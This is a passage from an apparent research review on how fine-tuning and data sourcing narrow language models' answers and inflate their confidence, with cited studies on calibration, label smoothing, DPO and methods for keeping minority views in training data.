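Simulated people can also be more consistent than real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated participants in a climate experiment that covered 62 countries. Among the real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11. It was 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, and rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour. The simulation therefore had too few people whose actions didn't match their beliefs, which would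 not be visible in the answers to either question alone.

Some benchmarks instead score how often a model predicts an individual's answer. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) reports an accuracy of only 30% to 40% on records from an international survey. Low accuracy is a problem for anyone simulating particular people, but accuracy is a poor measure of how varied a model's answers are. A model that always answered A would correctly predict the answers of 70% of the forum's members, while one that sampled from the forum's exact shares would be right only 54% of the time. Developers who select models by accuracy could therefore end up favouring sharpening.

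### Wording, forced choice and language

Some of the gap between models and people could come from how researchers word their questions, which clearly has a large effect on individual results. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, 30% of the answers were "diamond" and 27% were "sapphire", but when the prompt asked for "a precious stone", 88% were "diamond". A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost variety. But rewording often just shifts the agreement to another answer. When an earlier panel of 44 models was asked for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Wording alone seems unlikely to produce the same tendency across 96 categories.

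A further weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a model may favour an option because of its letter or position. Hou and Wang describe tests in which many models' answers became more evenly spread across the options when researchers randomised the option order. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and option orders, and their overall findings held. They leave open whether the models would express the same opinions in ordinary conversation.

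Forcing a model to choose one option or one word does not explain most of the convergence. Parikh also ran the prompts without the one-word limit and took the first answer in each reply. "Oak" still made up 95% of tree answers, and "rose" fell from 93% to 85% of flower answers. The limit had a larger effect on names. "Picasso" was the most common painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when models could write a full name.

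In the five-country survey, the models wrote their own replies, while people had to choose from a list. Someone who picks a religious reply from a list might not write one if asked for advice. A smaller preliminary study partly addresses this, because about 200 people in each country also wrote their own replies. In that study, people differed mainly along the same two value axes. However, the published comparison with the models uses only the choices from the list.

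The results do not fully generalise across languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a weaker version of the same slant in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The 41% figure applies only to replies in English. Language cannot explain the gap between the models' English replies and American participants, who also read the responses in English. Parikh's prompts were all in English, so the preference for "oak" may come from English text and be absent from a census in Hindi.

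The settings of a commercial service are another possible cause, and outsiders can rarely control them. Of the 105 services in Parikh's census, 47 appeared to ignore a request for a temperature of 0, so their real sampling settings are uncertain. Parikh could switch written-out reasoning on or off for 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. On average, the answers these 25 models gave with reasoning on were about 1.5 times as common among the rest of the panel as those they gave with it off. Part of what looks like an effect of training may therefore disappear with a different setting.

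### Tracing the gap to a source

A gap that remains after these checks could still come from a narrow source, from sharpening, or from both. Telling these causes apart requires the source's own answers, which nobody outside the company has for most commercial models.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the raters described in an earlier OpenAI paper, who were mostly young and had degrees. Almost none of those raters were 65 or older, and the models matched that age group poorly. But OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models or described the raters who worked on them, so Santurkar and colleagues declined to conclude that the raters caused the pattern. Their results also give a reason to doubt that explanation, because the untuned models, which had no raters, matched people over 65 poorly too.

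The models in the census came from more than 20 developers, so any one company's raters are unlikely to explain the answers the models share. Similar pretraining text or training on one another's output could explain them. Models from the same family also shared particular rare answers more often than Parikh's simulations predicted, which suggests that each developer's choices also influence which answers its models share.

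Two DeepSeek models built from the same base model show how much those choices can matter. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven. Training on another model's output does not by itself determine how repetitive a model becomes. V3-0324 was trained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model, which would fit the idea that a narrow teacher produces a narrow student, but V3.2 also has machine-written reasoning in its ancestry and was one of the most varied models in the census.

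Parikh sampled three open models at each stage of training and counted how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Stage | Olmo 3.1 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After preference tuning | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

In all three, the largest shift towards the common answer came with SFT. Some of that shift is just the model learning to answer the question. To separate this from a change in preference, Parikh measured the probability that the models assigned to each of about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not change how often the largest model ranked the favourite first, but it raised the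 favourite's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. This supports Fortier and colleagues' view that fine-tuning amplifies existing preferences.

"Serendipity" is an exception. When Parikh asked the largest Olmo base model for a word about 200 times, it never answered "serendipity". After SFT this was the top answer, at 14%, although later training reduced it to 2%. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these involve a simulated tool that returns random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. The examples may explain why the word became the model's top answer, but nobody has yet tested this by training the model without them.

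## How fine-tuning affects a model's confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four different things, and fine-tuning can change one of them without changing the others. For example, a model may answer "oak" eight times out of eight, but that consistency doesn't show whether it would call the answer certain if asked.

### Four kinds of confidence

Suppose training on the forum's posts has left a model with almost all its probability on answer A.

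| Kind of confidence | How to measure it | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Read it from the model's output probabilities | Close to 100% |
| Agreement among samples | Ask the question ten times and count matching answers | 10 out of 10 |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model how sure it is | Could be any figure |
| Assured tone | Judge the wording ("It's A" or "It may be A") | Could be either |

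The ten matching answers show only that the model puts most of its probability on A. They are not evidence that A is true, because all ten come from the same model and share its mistakes. They are also a poor guide to the share of people who would answer A, which is 70% on the forum and 40% among the public.

Agreement also depends on the sampling settings, even when the model's learned probabilities stay the same. A model that had perfectly learned the forum's 70/20/10 split, with A at 70%, would give A ten times out of ten in about 3% of trials at a temperature of 1, in 38% at a temperature of 0.5, and in all of them with greedy decoding.

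### Overconfidence in languages outside the training data

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested what happens when fine-tuning data leave out most of the languages a model will be used in. They fine-tuned three small open models on instructions in high-resource languages (those with plenty of available text). They gave the models multiple-choice knowledge questions in many languages and measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the option it chose.

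The GlobalMMLU benchmark contains the same questions in 42 languages. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B answered 43.1% of them correctly, with a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.023. After fine-tuning on the OpenHermes dataset, its accuracy rose by less than one point, to 43.9%, while its calibration error roughly tripled, to 0.071. In Yoruba, a West African language absent from the fine-tuning data, the model's confidence rose but its accuracy did not change.

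The size of the effect varied a lot. The calibration error of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, rose from 0.051 to 0.317 on the same test. On a harder benchmark, Mistral 7B's error fell from 0.150 to 0.132 because its accuracy improved by almost four points.

These results show that fine-tuning can make a model more confident on questions where it has learned almost nothing new, but not that the narrow range of languages was the cause. Calibration got worse in every language tested, and the study had no comparison model fine-tuned on all of them, so instruction tuning on any data might have had the same effect.

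### Label smoothing

When a prompt has only one example response, ordinary SFT keeps pushing the probability of each token in that response towards 100%. Label smoothing sets a lower target, and the loss increases if the probability goes above it. With a smoothing rate β and K possible tokens, the target is 1 − β + β/K for the example's token and β/K for each of the others. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so with β at 0.1 the example's token has a target just above 90% and every other token has a target below one in a million.

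With smoothing, Llama's calibration error on GlobalMMLU after fine-tuning was 0.032 instead of 0.071, and its accuracy was almost the same, at 43.8%. Gemma's error was 0.044 instead of 0.317. Smoothing reduced the error in all 12 combinations of model, fine-tuning data and benchmark that Huang, Lu and colleagues tested, although they warn that too much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

Label smoothing cannot correct source bias, because it takes probability from the example's answer and shares it equally among all the alternatives, regardless of how popular each one is. With β at 0.1, it would change the target for the forum's three answers from 70/20/10 to about 66/21/12. This is slightly closer to the public's 40/35/25, but only because the public is more evenly divided than the forum.

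### More examples and more passes

The amount of fine-tuning also affects how useful confidence scores are, though not in a predictable direction. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, and tested whether each of 12 confidence scores ranked better outputs above worse ones. The ranking got worse after fine-tuning in 112 of the 216 combinations of task, model and score, and better in the other 104.

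That comparison puts the models before fine-tuning at a slight disadvantage, because they had not yet learned to do the tasks. With the model after one pass through the data as the baseline, the ranking still got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those changes were statistically significant. A single extra pass could lower the result by as much as 0.29, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The number of examples, which ranged from 100 to 2,000, made a significant difference in 31 combinations, but in only 13 when every model trained for the same number of steps.

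The two main types of score tended to go wrong in opposite directions. Scores based on probability often rose when the output had not improved. One model had correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that this never happens, with a confidence of 0.70. Scores based on agreement more often became too low. (The samples in this study came from randomly switching off parts of the network, so ordinary repeated sampling might behave differently.)

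On some tasks, confidence was also slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data, regardless of their quality. If that held for a model trained on forum posts, its confidence would be higher on the subjects the forum's members discussed most, even where the members were wrong.

A ranking measure would not detect the kind of harm that Huang, Lu and colleagues found. If the model's confidence in every answer rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same but the calibration error would grow.

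### Confident errors after preference tuning

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tracked confidence through every stage of training. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The table shows their results for Tülu 3 8B. Every column except the last gives shares of all the questions.

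| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference tuning | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The number of confident errors rose from 63 to 852. Much of that increase came from the model giving confident answers more often, including correct ones, so the share of confident answers that were wrong (last column) is a fairer measure. The base model stayed within the 5% maximum expected of a well-calibrated model, but the finished model exceeded it. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so a change in length does not explain the result.

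A second experiment repeated preference tuning with DPO up to ten times on the same data, starting from an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, then fell to 2,137 after ten. Calibration error kept growing, from 0.282 after one pass to 0.410 after ten, and accuracy dropped from 47.6% to 42.9%, so the late fall in confident errors was not a recovery. The repeated passes were meant as a stress test, and the harm after one pass was much smaller.

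They trace the problem to DPO's penalty, which keeps falling as the preferred response's lead over the rejected one grows. Training therefore never stops pushing the model to widen the lead, though the push weakens, even if the model doesn't know the fact in question. When they limited the lead, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes instead of 2,409, which supports their explanation.

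This may matter more when there are few raters. If many people judge the same pair and some disagree, the minority's votes keep the lead finite. A pair with only one verdict has no opposing votes, so its lead can keep growing.

### When the same wrong answer keeps coming back

Developers often treat agreement among samples as a sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question, collected by 53 people on a university course. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. In those cases, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was right slightly more often.

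Higher agreement still went with more correct answers in every comparison, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Some of the agreement came from models favouring an option because of its position in the list. The course had not recorded the exact model versions, but Ding found the same pattern in a smaller test that recorded them.

Newer models also repeat some of their mistakes when asked again. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong, and for four of those it gave the same wrong answer in all three extra samples. Claude Sonnet 5 did this for two of its eight errors. Asking the models how sure they were was a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones than checking whether their samples agreed. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer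 from DeepSeek Flash, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 96% of the time, compared with 77% for agreement. These percentages are rough because the model made only nine errors.

Huang, Li and colleagues report that 68% of the confident errors in their tuned models came back identically when they sampled again. However, they used a top-p cut-off of 0.9, which discards every alternative to a token with a probability of at least 90%, so most of these answers had little chance to vary.

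A model's answers can become more repetitive without further training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with written-out reasoning switched on and off. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. Reasoning increased the match rate in all ten comparisons. It also made errors less frequent, so majority voting did not clearly suffer overall, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by looking for disagreement.

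Survey researchers can make the same mistake by treating repeated samples as extra respondents. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) warn in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* that using too many simulated answers makes the margin of error too narrow. Suppose a model answers A 91% of the time, while 40% of the public does. With 100 samples, the usual margin of error is about 6 points either way, and with 10,000 it is about 0.6. Both ranges are far from 40%, but the narrower one looks more trustworthy. Extra samples estimate the model's answers more precisely but add no information about people.

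### Confidence in a model's own answers

Stated confidence depends partly on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. Across six open models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and calibration error by 0.131. Adding the chat format raised the error by another 0.027, so most of the increase came from tuning.

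They then showed each model a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the user's message or in the assistant's reply. The models were more confident in the same answer when it was in the assistant's reply, by 18 points on average when they stated a percentage and by 27 when they chose a phrase such as "very high". GPT-5.2 showed smaller gaps of 11 and 22 points.

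Only one of the four answers could be right, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. When the answers were in the assistant's reply, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. The total was still between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message. The researchers had supplied every answer, including ones the model would not have chosen. The bias therefore seems to come from labeling an answer as the assistant's, whether or not the model produced it.

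After tuning, these models' stated confidence percentages had calibration errors between 0.41 and 0.71 in the chat format, while Meyer and colleagues found errors of only 0.03 and 0.05. Both the models and the tests differed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test included three wrong answers for every right one, while the models in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test rated only their own answers, more than 90% of which were right. Wording also affects stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, the model's confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers.

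Fine-tuning can change a model's tone more easily than its calibration. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples a model repeatedly, adds hedges to its answers to match the confidence shown by the samples, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The method aims to change the wording without changing the underlying answer probabilities. A model that always answers A would learn to state it with complete assurance, because its samples never disagree. Its wording would accurately reflect its own confidence but mislead anyone who wanted to know what the public thinks.

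Fine-tuning can change both a model's answer and how confidently the model states it. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model first said without hedging that Rosie Perez was the dancer who stayed on a television show for five seasons. After fine-tuning, it said the dancer was "likely" Deidre Lang.

### Opinions and single communities

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with right answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to subjective tasks. This gap is serious because much of the worry about narrow sources concerns opinions.

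The closest evidence comes from tasks where people often disagree about how to label a text. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, fine-tuned two models to detect sarcasm, offensiveness and positive or negative emotion. They compared each model's confidence with the share of human raters who chose each label. When the training data contained only the majority's label, many of the models' probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, even for texts the raters disagreed about.

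Despite this, in five of six comparisons, the average gap between the models' probabilities and the raters' shares was smaller after fine-tuning than with a two-example prompt. This is probably because the fine-tuned models picked the majority's label more often. Suppose 70% of raters find a post offensive and a model is 95% sure that it is not. The gap is 65 points. If training makes the model 95% sure that the post is offensive, the gap falls to 25 points, though the model is just as overconfident about how much people agree. When the training examples also included an explanation and a confidence score, the average gap fell further, from 0.19–0.31 to 0.13–0.19.

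A model's confidence can also be unrelated to human disagreement. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.04 between the two in the moderation of online comments. The model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that raters disagreed about. Breaking the task into smaller questions and measuring how much the model's answers varied gave a correlation of 0.60 with human disagreement, so the model's outputs contained information about disagreement that its confidence score did not reflect.

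No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on one community's opinions and then tested how certain it claims to be, or how many other people it expects to agree. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) comes closest, and its results suggest that narrow fine-tuning can make a model less confident. Before fine-tuning, a chat model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number in eight of nine political questions. Two versions fine-tuned on regional preferences for sports teams, one southern and one coastal, spread their probability more widely. Some of that spread may be confusion. When the southern version gave the answer most opposed to gay marriage and was asked to elaborate, some of its replies defended the answer and others reversed it.

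## Choosing and collecting data to keep minority answers

Source bias is easiest to correct before training, while a developer can still change who supplies the text and ratings. If the fine-tuning data leave out a minority's answer entirely, the model can only get it from pretraining, and fine-tuning may suppress it. Even good data will not stop preference tuning or a low temperature from later concentrating the model's output on its most likely answers.

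### Naming the target and recording the sources

A developer first has to decide whose range of answers the model should reflect. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, chose the national populations of 20 countries. They drew 100 respondents for each chosen country from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, and matched each sample to the country's mix of sex, age and education. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who ran the five-country survey of everyday requests, instead wanted the raters for their Community Alignment dataset to resemble each country's users of generative AI. If those users are younger or better educated than other adults, even a dataset that represents them perfectly would be a biased sample of the public.

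The developer also needs a record of who wrote and who rated each example, including any models. In PLURAL, survey respondents supplied the values, but GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote the text. The models turned each respondent's survey answers into requests for advice, each with one response that fitted the person's values and one that did not. This conversion lost some of the differences between countries. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers, but only 78% using the generated text, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding more models as writers is a poor substitute for missing people, since the wider sources in Olmo 3 made little difference to variety on open-ended prompts.

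### Counting people instead of posts

A large dataset can come from a small number of people. The table compares PLURAL and Community Alignment with PRISM and with HH, a widely used set of preference ratings from Anthropic.

| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 |
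| PLURAL | About 500,000 | 2,000 | About 250 |

HH is even narrower than its average suggests, because 28 of the 115 raters made most of the comparisons.

To count people equally, a developer can divide each post's weight by the number of posts its writer contributed. In the earlier example, where forum members who answered A posted five times as often as the others, this would bring the answers' shares back from 92/5/3 to 70/20/10. The reweighting would not add the views of members who never post.

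A cap on each writer's posts is cruder but often good enough. In the earlier example of 20 writers, one of whom wrote half the posts, the data were as narrow as if fewer than four people had contributed equally. If there were 1,000 posts and the developer kept at most 50 per writer, that number would rise to about 19. The cap would remove 450 posts, all from the most prolific writer.

### A reweighting example

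Even when each person counts once, some groups may make up too large a share of the answers. If respondents' ages do not match those of the target population, for example, the weight for each age group is its share of that population divided by its share of the answers.

| Age group | Answers | Share of target | Weight | Weighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 70 | 40% | 0.57 | 40 |
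| 35 to 54 | 20 | 35% | 1.75 | 35 |
| 55 and over | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 25 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer multiplies each example's penalty by its weight. Suppose seven people in the youngest group and six in each of the older groups answer "yes". Those answers make up 19% of the total before weighting and 29.5% after, because a larger share of people in the older groups say yes.

The correction makes the result less precise. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 100² / 146.6, or about 68. The weighted shares are about as uncertain as those from 68 people drawn at random from the target population. Each person over 55 now moves the result by 2.5 percentage points.

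Deleting answers until the groups match the target would be worse, because with only ten people over 55, the largest matching sample has 40 people (16, 14 and 10). Collecting another 75 answers from the two older groups would be better, because the sample would then match the target without discarding anyone and would have 175 people.

Weighting also cannot restore a view that nobody in the data expressed. Suppose 5% of people over 55 hold a view that no younger person shares. There is about a 60% chance that none of the ten older contributors holds it. If one does, weighting gives the view 2.5% of the total, twice its true share of 1.25%.

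### Keeping disagreement between raters

When several people rate the same example, developers often keep only the majority's label. They can instead use a soft label, which *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes as a probability distribution over the possible labels. In the simplest version, if seven of ten raters call a comment offensive, the soft label is 70% offensive and 30% not offensive.

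Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. About 85% of the time, the raters disagreed at least slightly. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven models on the toxicity ratings and measured how toxic the models' output was.

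| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority did. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since the full set had about three times as many ratings as the majority version. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves only one per response, probably because a single strong objection changes an average but not a majority. The experiment measured toxicity, so it does not show whether the models' answers became more varied.

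Evidence on soft labels from classifiers is mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tests classifiers that detect arguments with an unstated premise. Soft labels raised the share of implicit cases found from 0.608 to 0.706, and raters disagreed most about these cases. However, the training objective changed along with the labels. In a study of sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), soft labels had less effect on how closely the models and raters agreed overall than on which comments they agreed on.

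Some disagreement is not worth keeping. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) lists inconsistency, misunderstanding and careless work among the causes of disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried to screen out careless raters using test questions with only one relevant response. For instance, a request for a school essay came with one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. They removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed this or other checks. Unlike a majority vote, such a test can remove careless raters without removing people for holding unusual opinions.

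### Recruiting the people who are missing

The first round of data collection for Community Alignment did not match its targets, so the researchers ran a second round aimed at the groups with too few raters. They then selected 2,215 of the 3,603 people to form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country.

Some gaps remained because of how the work was set up. People over 55 had so much trouble with the rating software that many needed help by video call. All raters needed some English, even those who rated responses in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance. About 82% of the Indian raters had a post-secondary qualification, and the figure was still 74% in the balanced subset. Representing Indian adults with this dataset would require recruiting people with less schooling, and probably translating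 the instructions first.

### Giving raters a real choice

Raters can only choose among the responses they see. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build preference data, Song (2026) points out that the method of generating responses limits which behaviours can enter training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a response that draws on their faith, but if all four candidate responses are secular, a religious rater can only choose the best secular one.

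Developers usually draw candidate responses independently, so raters seldom see the kinds of response that the model rarely produces. In the earlier finding, 15% of sets of four included a traditional response. If the chance of a traditional response were the same for every request, only about 4% of individual responses would be traditional. A developer would then need about 23 responses per request to include a traditional one 60% of the time, which is far too many for a rater to read.

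Negatively correlated sampling makes a kind of response less likely to appear again once a set contains it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this by prompting one model for four responses representing "diverse values", without naming any values. Averaged across models, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%. The models could therefore already write such responses but did so less often by default.

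This method still depends on a model to determine what counts as diverse, and it left 40% of the sets without a traditional response. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes an alternative that uses comments people wrote on Reddit. It selects comments that are relevant to the request but unlike those already chosen, and mixes popular comments with unpopular ones. The selection could include views that a model would not generate, but only if someone on the forum has posted them.

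### Testing what the choices can teach

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether more varied candidate responses help training by building three datasets from the same PRISM requests. The first used ordinary sampling from one Llama model, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated sampling from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then acted as a rater who consistently preferred one of four kinds of values, and the researchers trained models on its choices.

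The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SFT and then DPO. Each figure is a win rate, the proportion of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's response closer to the preferred values than the original model's. If training had no effect, the win rate would be about 50%.

| Preferred values | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, negatively correlated sampling |
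|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Negatively correlated sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons across two model sizes and four training or prompting methods. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt. Candidates from 21 models were usually much less useful than varied candidates from a single model, which suggests that the models shared many defaults.

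GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the test shows that the models could learn GPT-4o's preferences, which may differ from people's. More importantly, win rate does not measure variety. A model that always gave a traditional response would do very well on the second row, even though it had lost every other view. The varied candidates make it possible to learn minority preferences, but the developer still has to decide how often the model should express each one.

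The full Community Alignment dataset contains ratings from people in five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the opening request in each conversation, raters saw three negatively correlated responses and one default response. Including the default was sensible because leaving it out would have hidden a popular preference. In the earlier survey, people chose Llama's default from 35% of the time in India to 61% of the time in the United States.

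At least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which gives developers some idea of how common each preference is. But if 10% of people prefer a response, there is a 35% chance that none of ten randomly chosen raters will pick it.

Training can also erase differences that the data contain. Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five countries in PLURAL. They scored the models' answers to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions and compared them with published scores for each country. Training reduced the average error by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India), but the five models still resembled one another far more than the countries did, and kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. With SFT instead of DPO, they kept 30%. The published scores are an imperfect guide to national values because they come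 from surveys of middle managers, but the difference between the two training methods does not depend on better data.

### Annotations that preserve the base model's variety

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues try to prevent this kind of loss by separating the content of a model's output from its style. Their method begins in pretraining. A separate model writes short tags for each passage, such as its topic, location and main characters, and the model being trained learns to predict the tags and then the passage.

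Each fine-tuning example consists of a prompt, tags for the response, and the response. The training loss applies to the response, and only rarely to the tags, to keep the format stable. The model therefore learns to write a good response for a given set of tags without learning which tags are common in the fine-tuning data. In use, the model first samples tags and then writes a response to match, and the software shows only the response.

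If one of the tags recorded the writer's opinion, the method could in principle help with the forum example. Suppose the base model gives answers A, B and C in the public's proportions of 40/35/25. Ordinary SFT on the forum's posts would move the split towards 70/20/10. With this method, the model would ideally keep its 40/35/25 split and learn from the forum only how to express each answer. It would also preserve any bias the base model already had.

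Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes and asked each for stories beginning "Once upon a time". They measured diversity as the average entropy of eight story characteristics, including the setting, genre and main character's name.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary base model | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with annotations | Share of lost diversity recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
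| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

With annotations, the largest model lost about a sixth as much diversity as it did with ordinary SFT, but the benefit was smaller at the other sizes. The largest model's average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly changed, at 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% without. One of the printed stories is set in Baghdad, whereas the ordinary model's version is set in a cottage. Another drifts from a rising crime rate to "the geographical context", so some of the variety may be incoherence. However, a model judge rated the stories' quality as similar overall.

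In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues deliberately narrowed the fine-tuning data, using sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics, and other sets with 8, 12 or 23 kinds of narrator. After ordinary SFT, models trained on less varied stories also wrote less varied stories. With annotations, narrowing the topics had much less effect, and narrowing the narrators had almost none. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a narrow source without becoming as narrow, at least in fiction. Neither experiment tested opinions or compared the models' answers with those of real people.

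A developer who fine-tunes an existing model cannot get the full benefit of tagging, because the full method also tags the pretraining text. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, less than halfway from the score with ordinary SFT to the score with the full method. Tagging the pretraining text took about three days on eight H100 processors, compared with about two days to pretrain the largest model on the same hardware. A developer could reuse the tags for larger models, so tagging would take less compute relative to pretraining as model size increased.

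### Demographic labels, costs and privacy

Demographic groups are convenient for weighting, but their members often disagree, as people within each country did in the five-country survey. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups defined by gender, ethnicity or politics and found scores from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Such disagreement may partly explain why balancing a small sample by ethnicity did not reliably help in the robbery experiment described earlier.

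Which demographic labels are most useful depends on the question. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) found that age, gender, education and type of job revealed little about most workplace attitudes, although they were more useful for job satisfaction. In *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender improved the match with human answers by 0.199 on one benchmark but only 0.023 on another. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) even reports that putting every available characteristic in the prompt made models agree less with human ratings. These studies mostly tested prompts or predictions instead of training data, but they suggest that a dataset with balanced labels may not contain a balanced set of views.

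If age were unrelated to the answers in the reweighting example, the weights would reduce the effective sample from 100 to 68 without correcting anything. A developer could instead ask contributors a few questions from a national survey and weight each contributor by their answers. This would check more directly whether contributors' opinions resemble the public's.

Collecting data carefully is expensive. The raters for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and the researchers also paid for training, quality checks and translation. Small developers may be better off adapting existing survey data.

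Detailed records also create a privacy problem, which is worst for the smallest groups. Only about two of the 703 Brazilian raters (0.3%) were Indigenous, and someone who saw their age, politics and conversations together might be able to identify them. The researchers told participants not to include names or contact details, but a description of someone's family or job can be enough to identify them. Records can also be incomplete. In the United States, 18% of raters did not give their ethnicity, so a developer would have to guess it to weight them by ethnicity.

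### Separating opinions from facts

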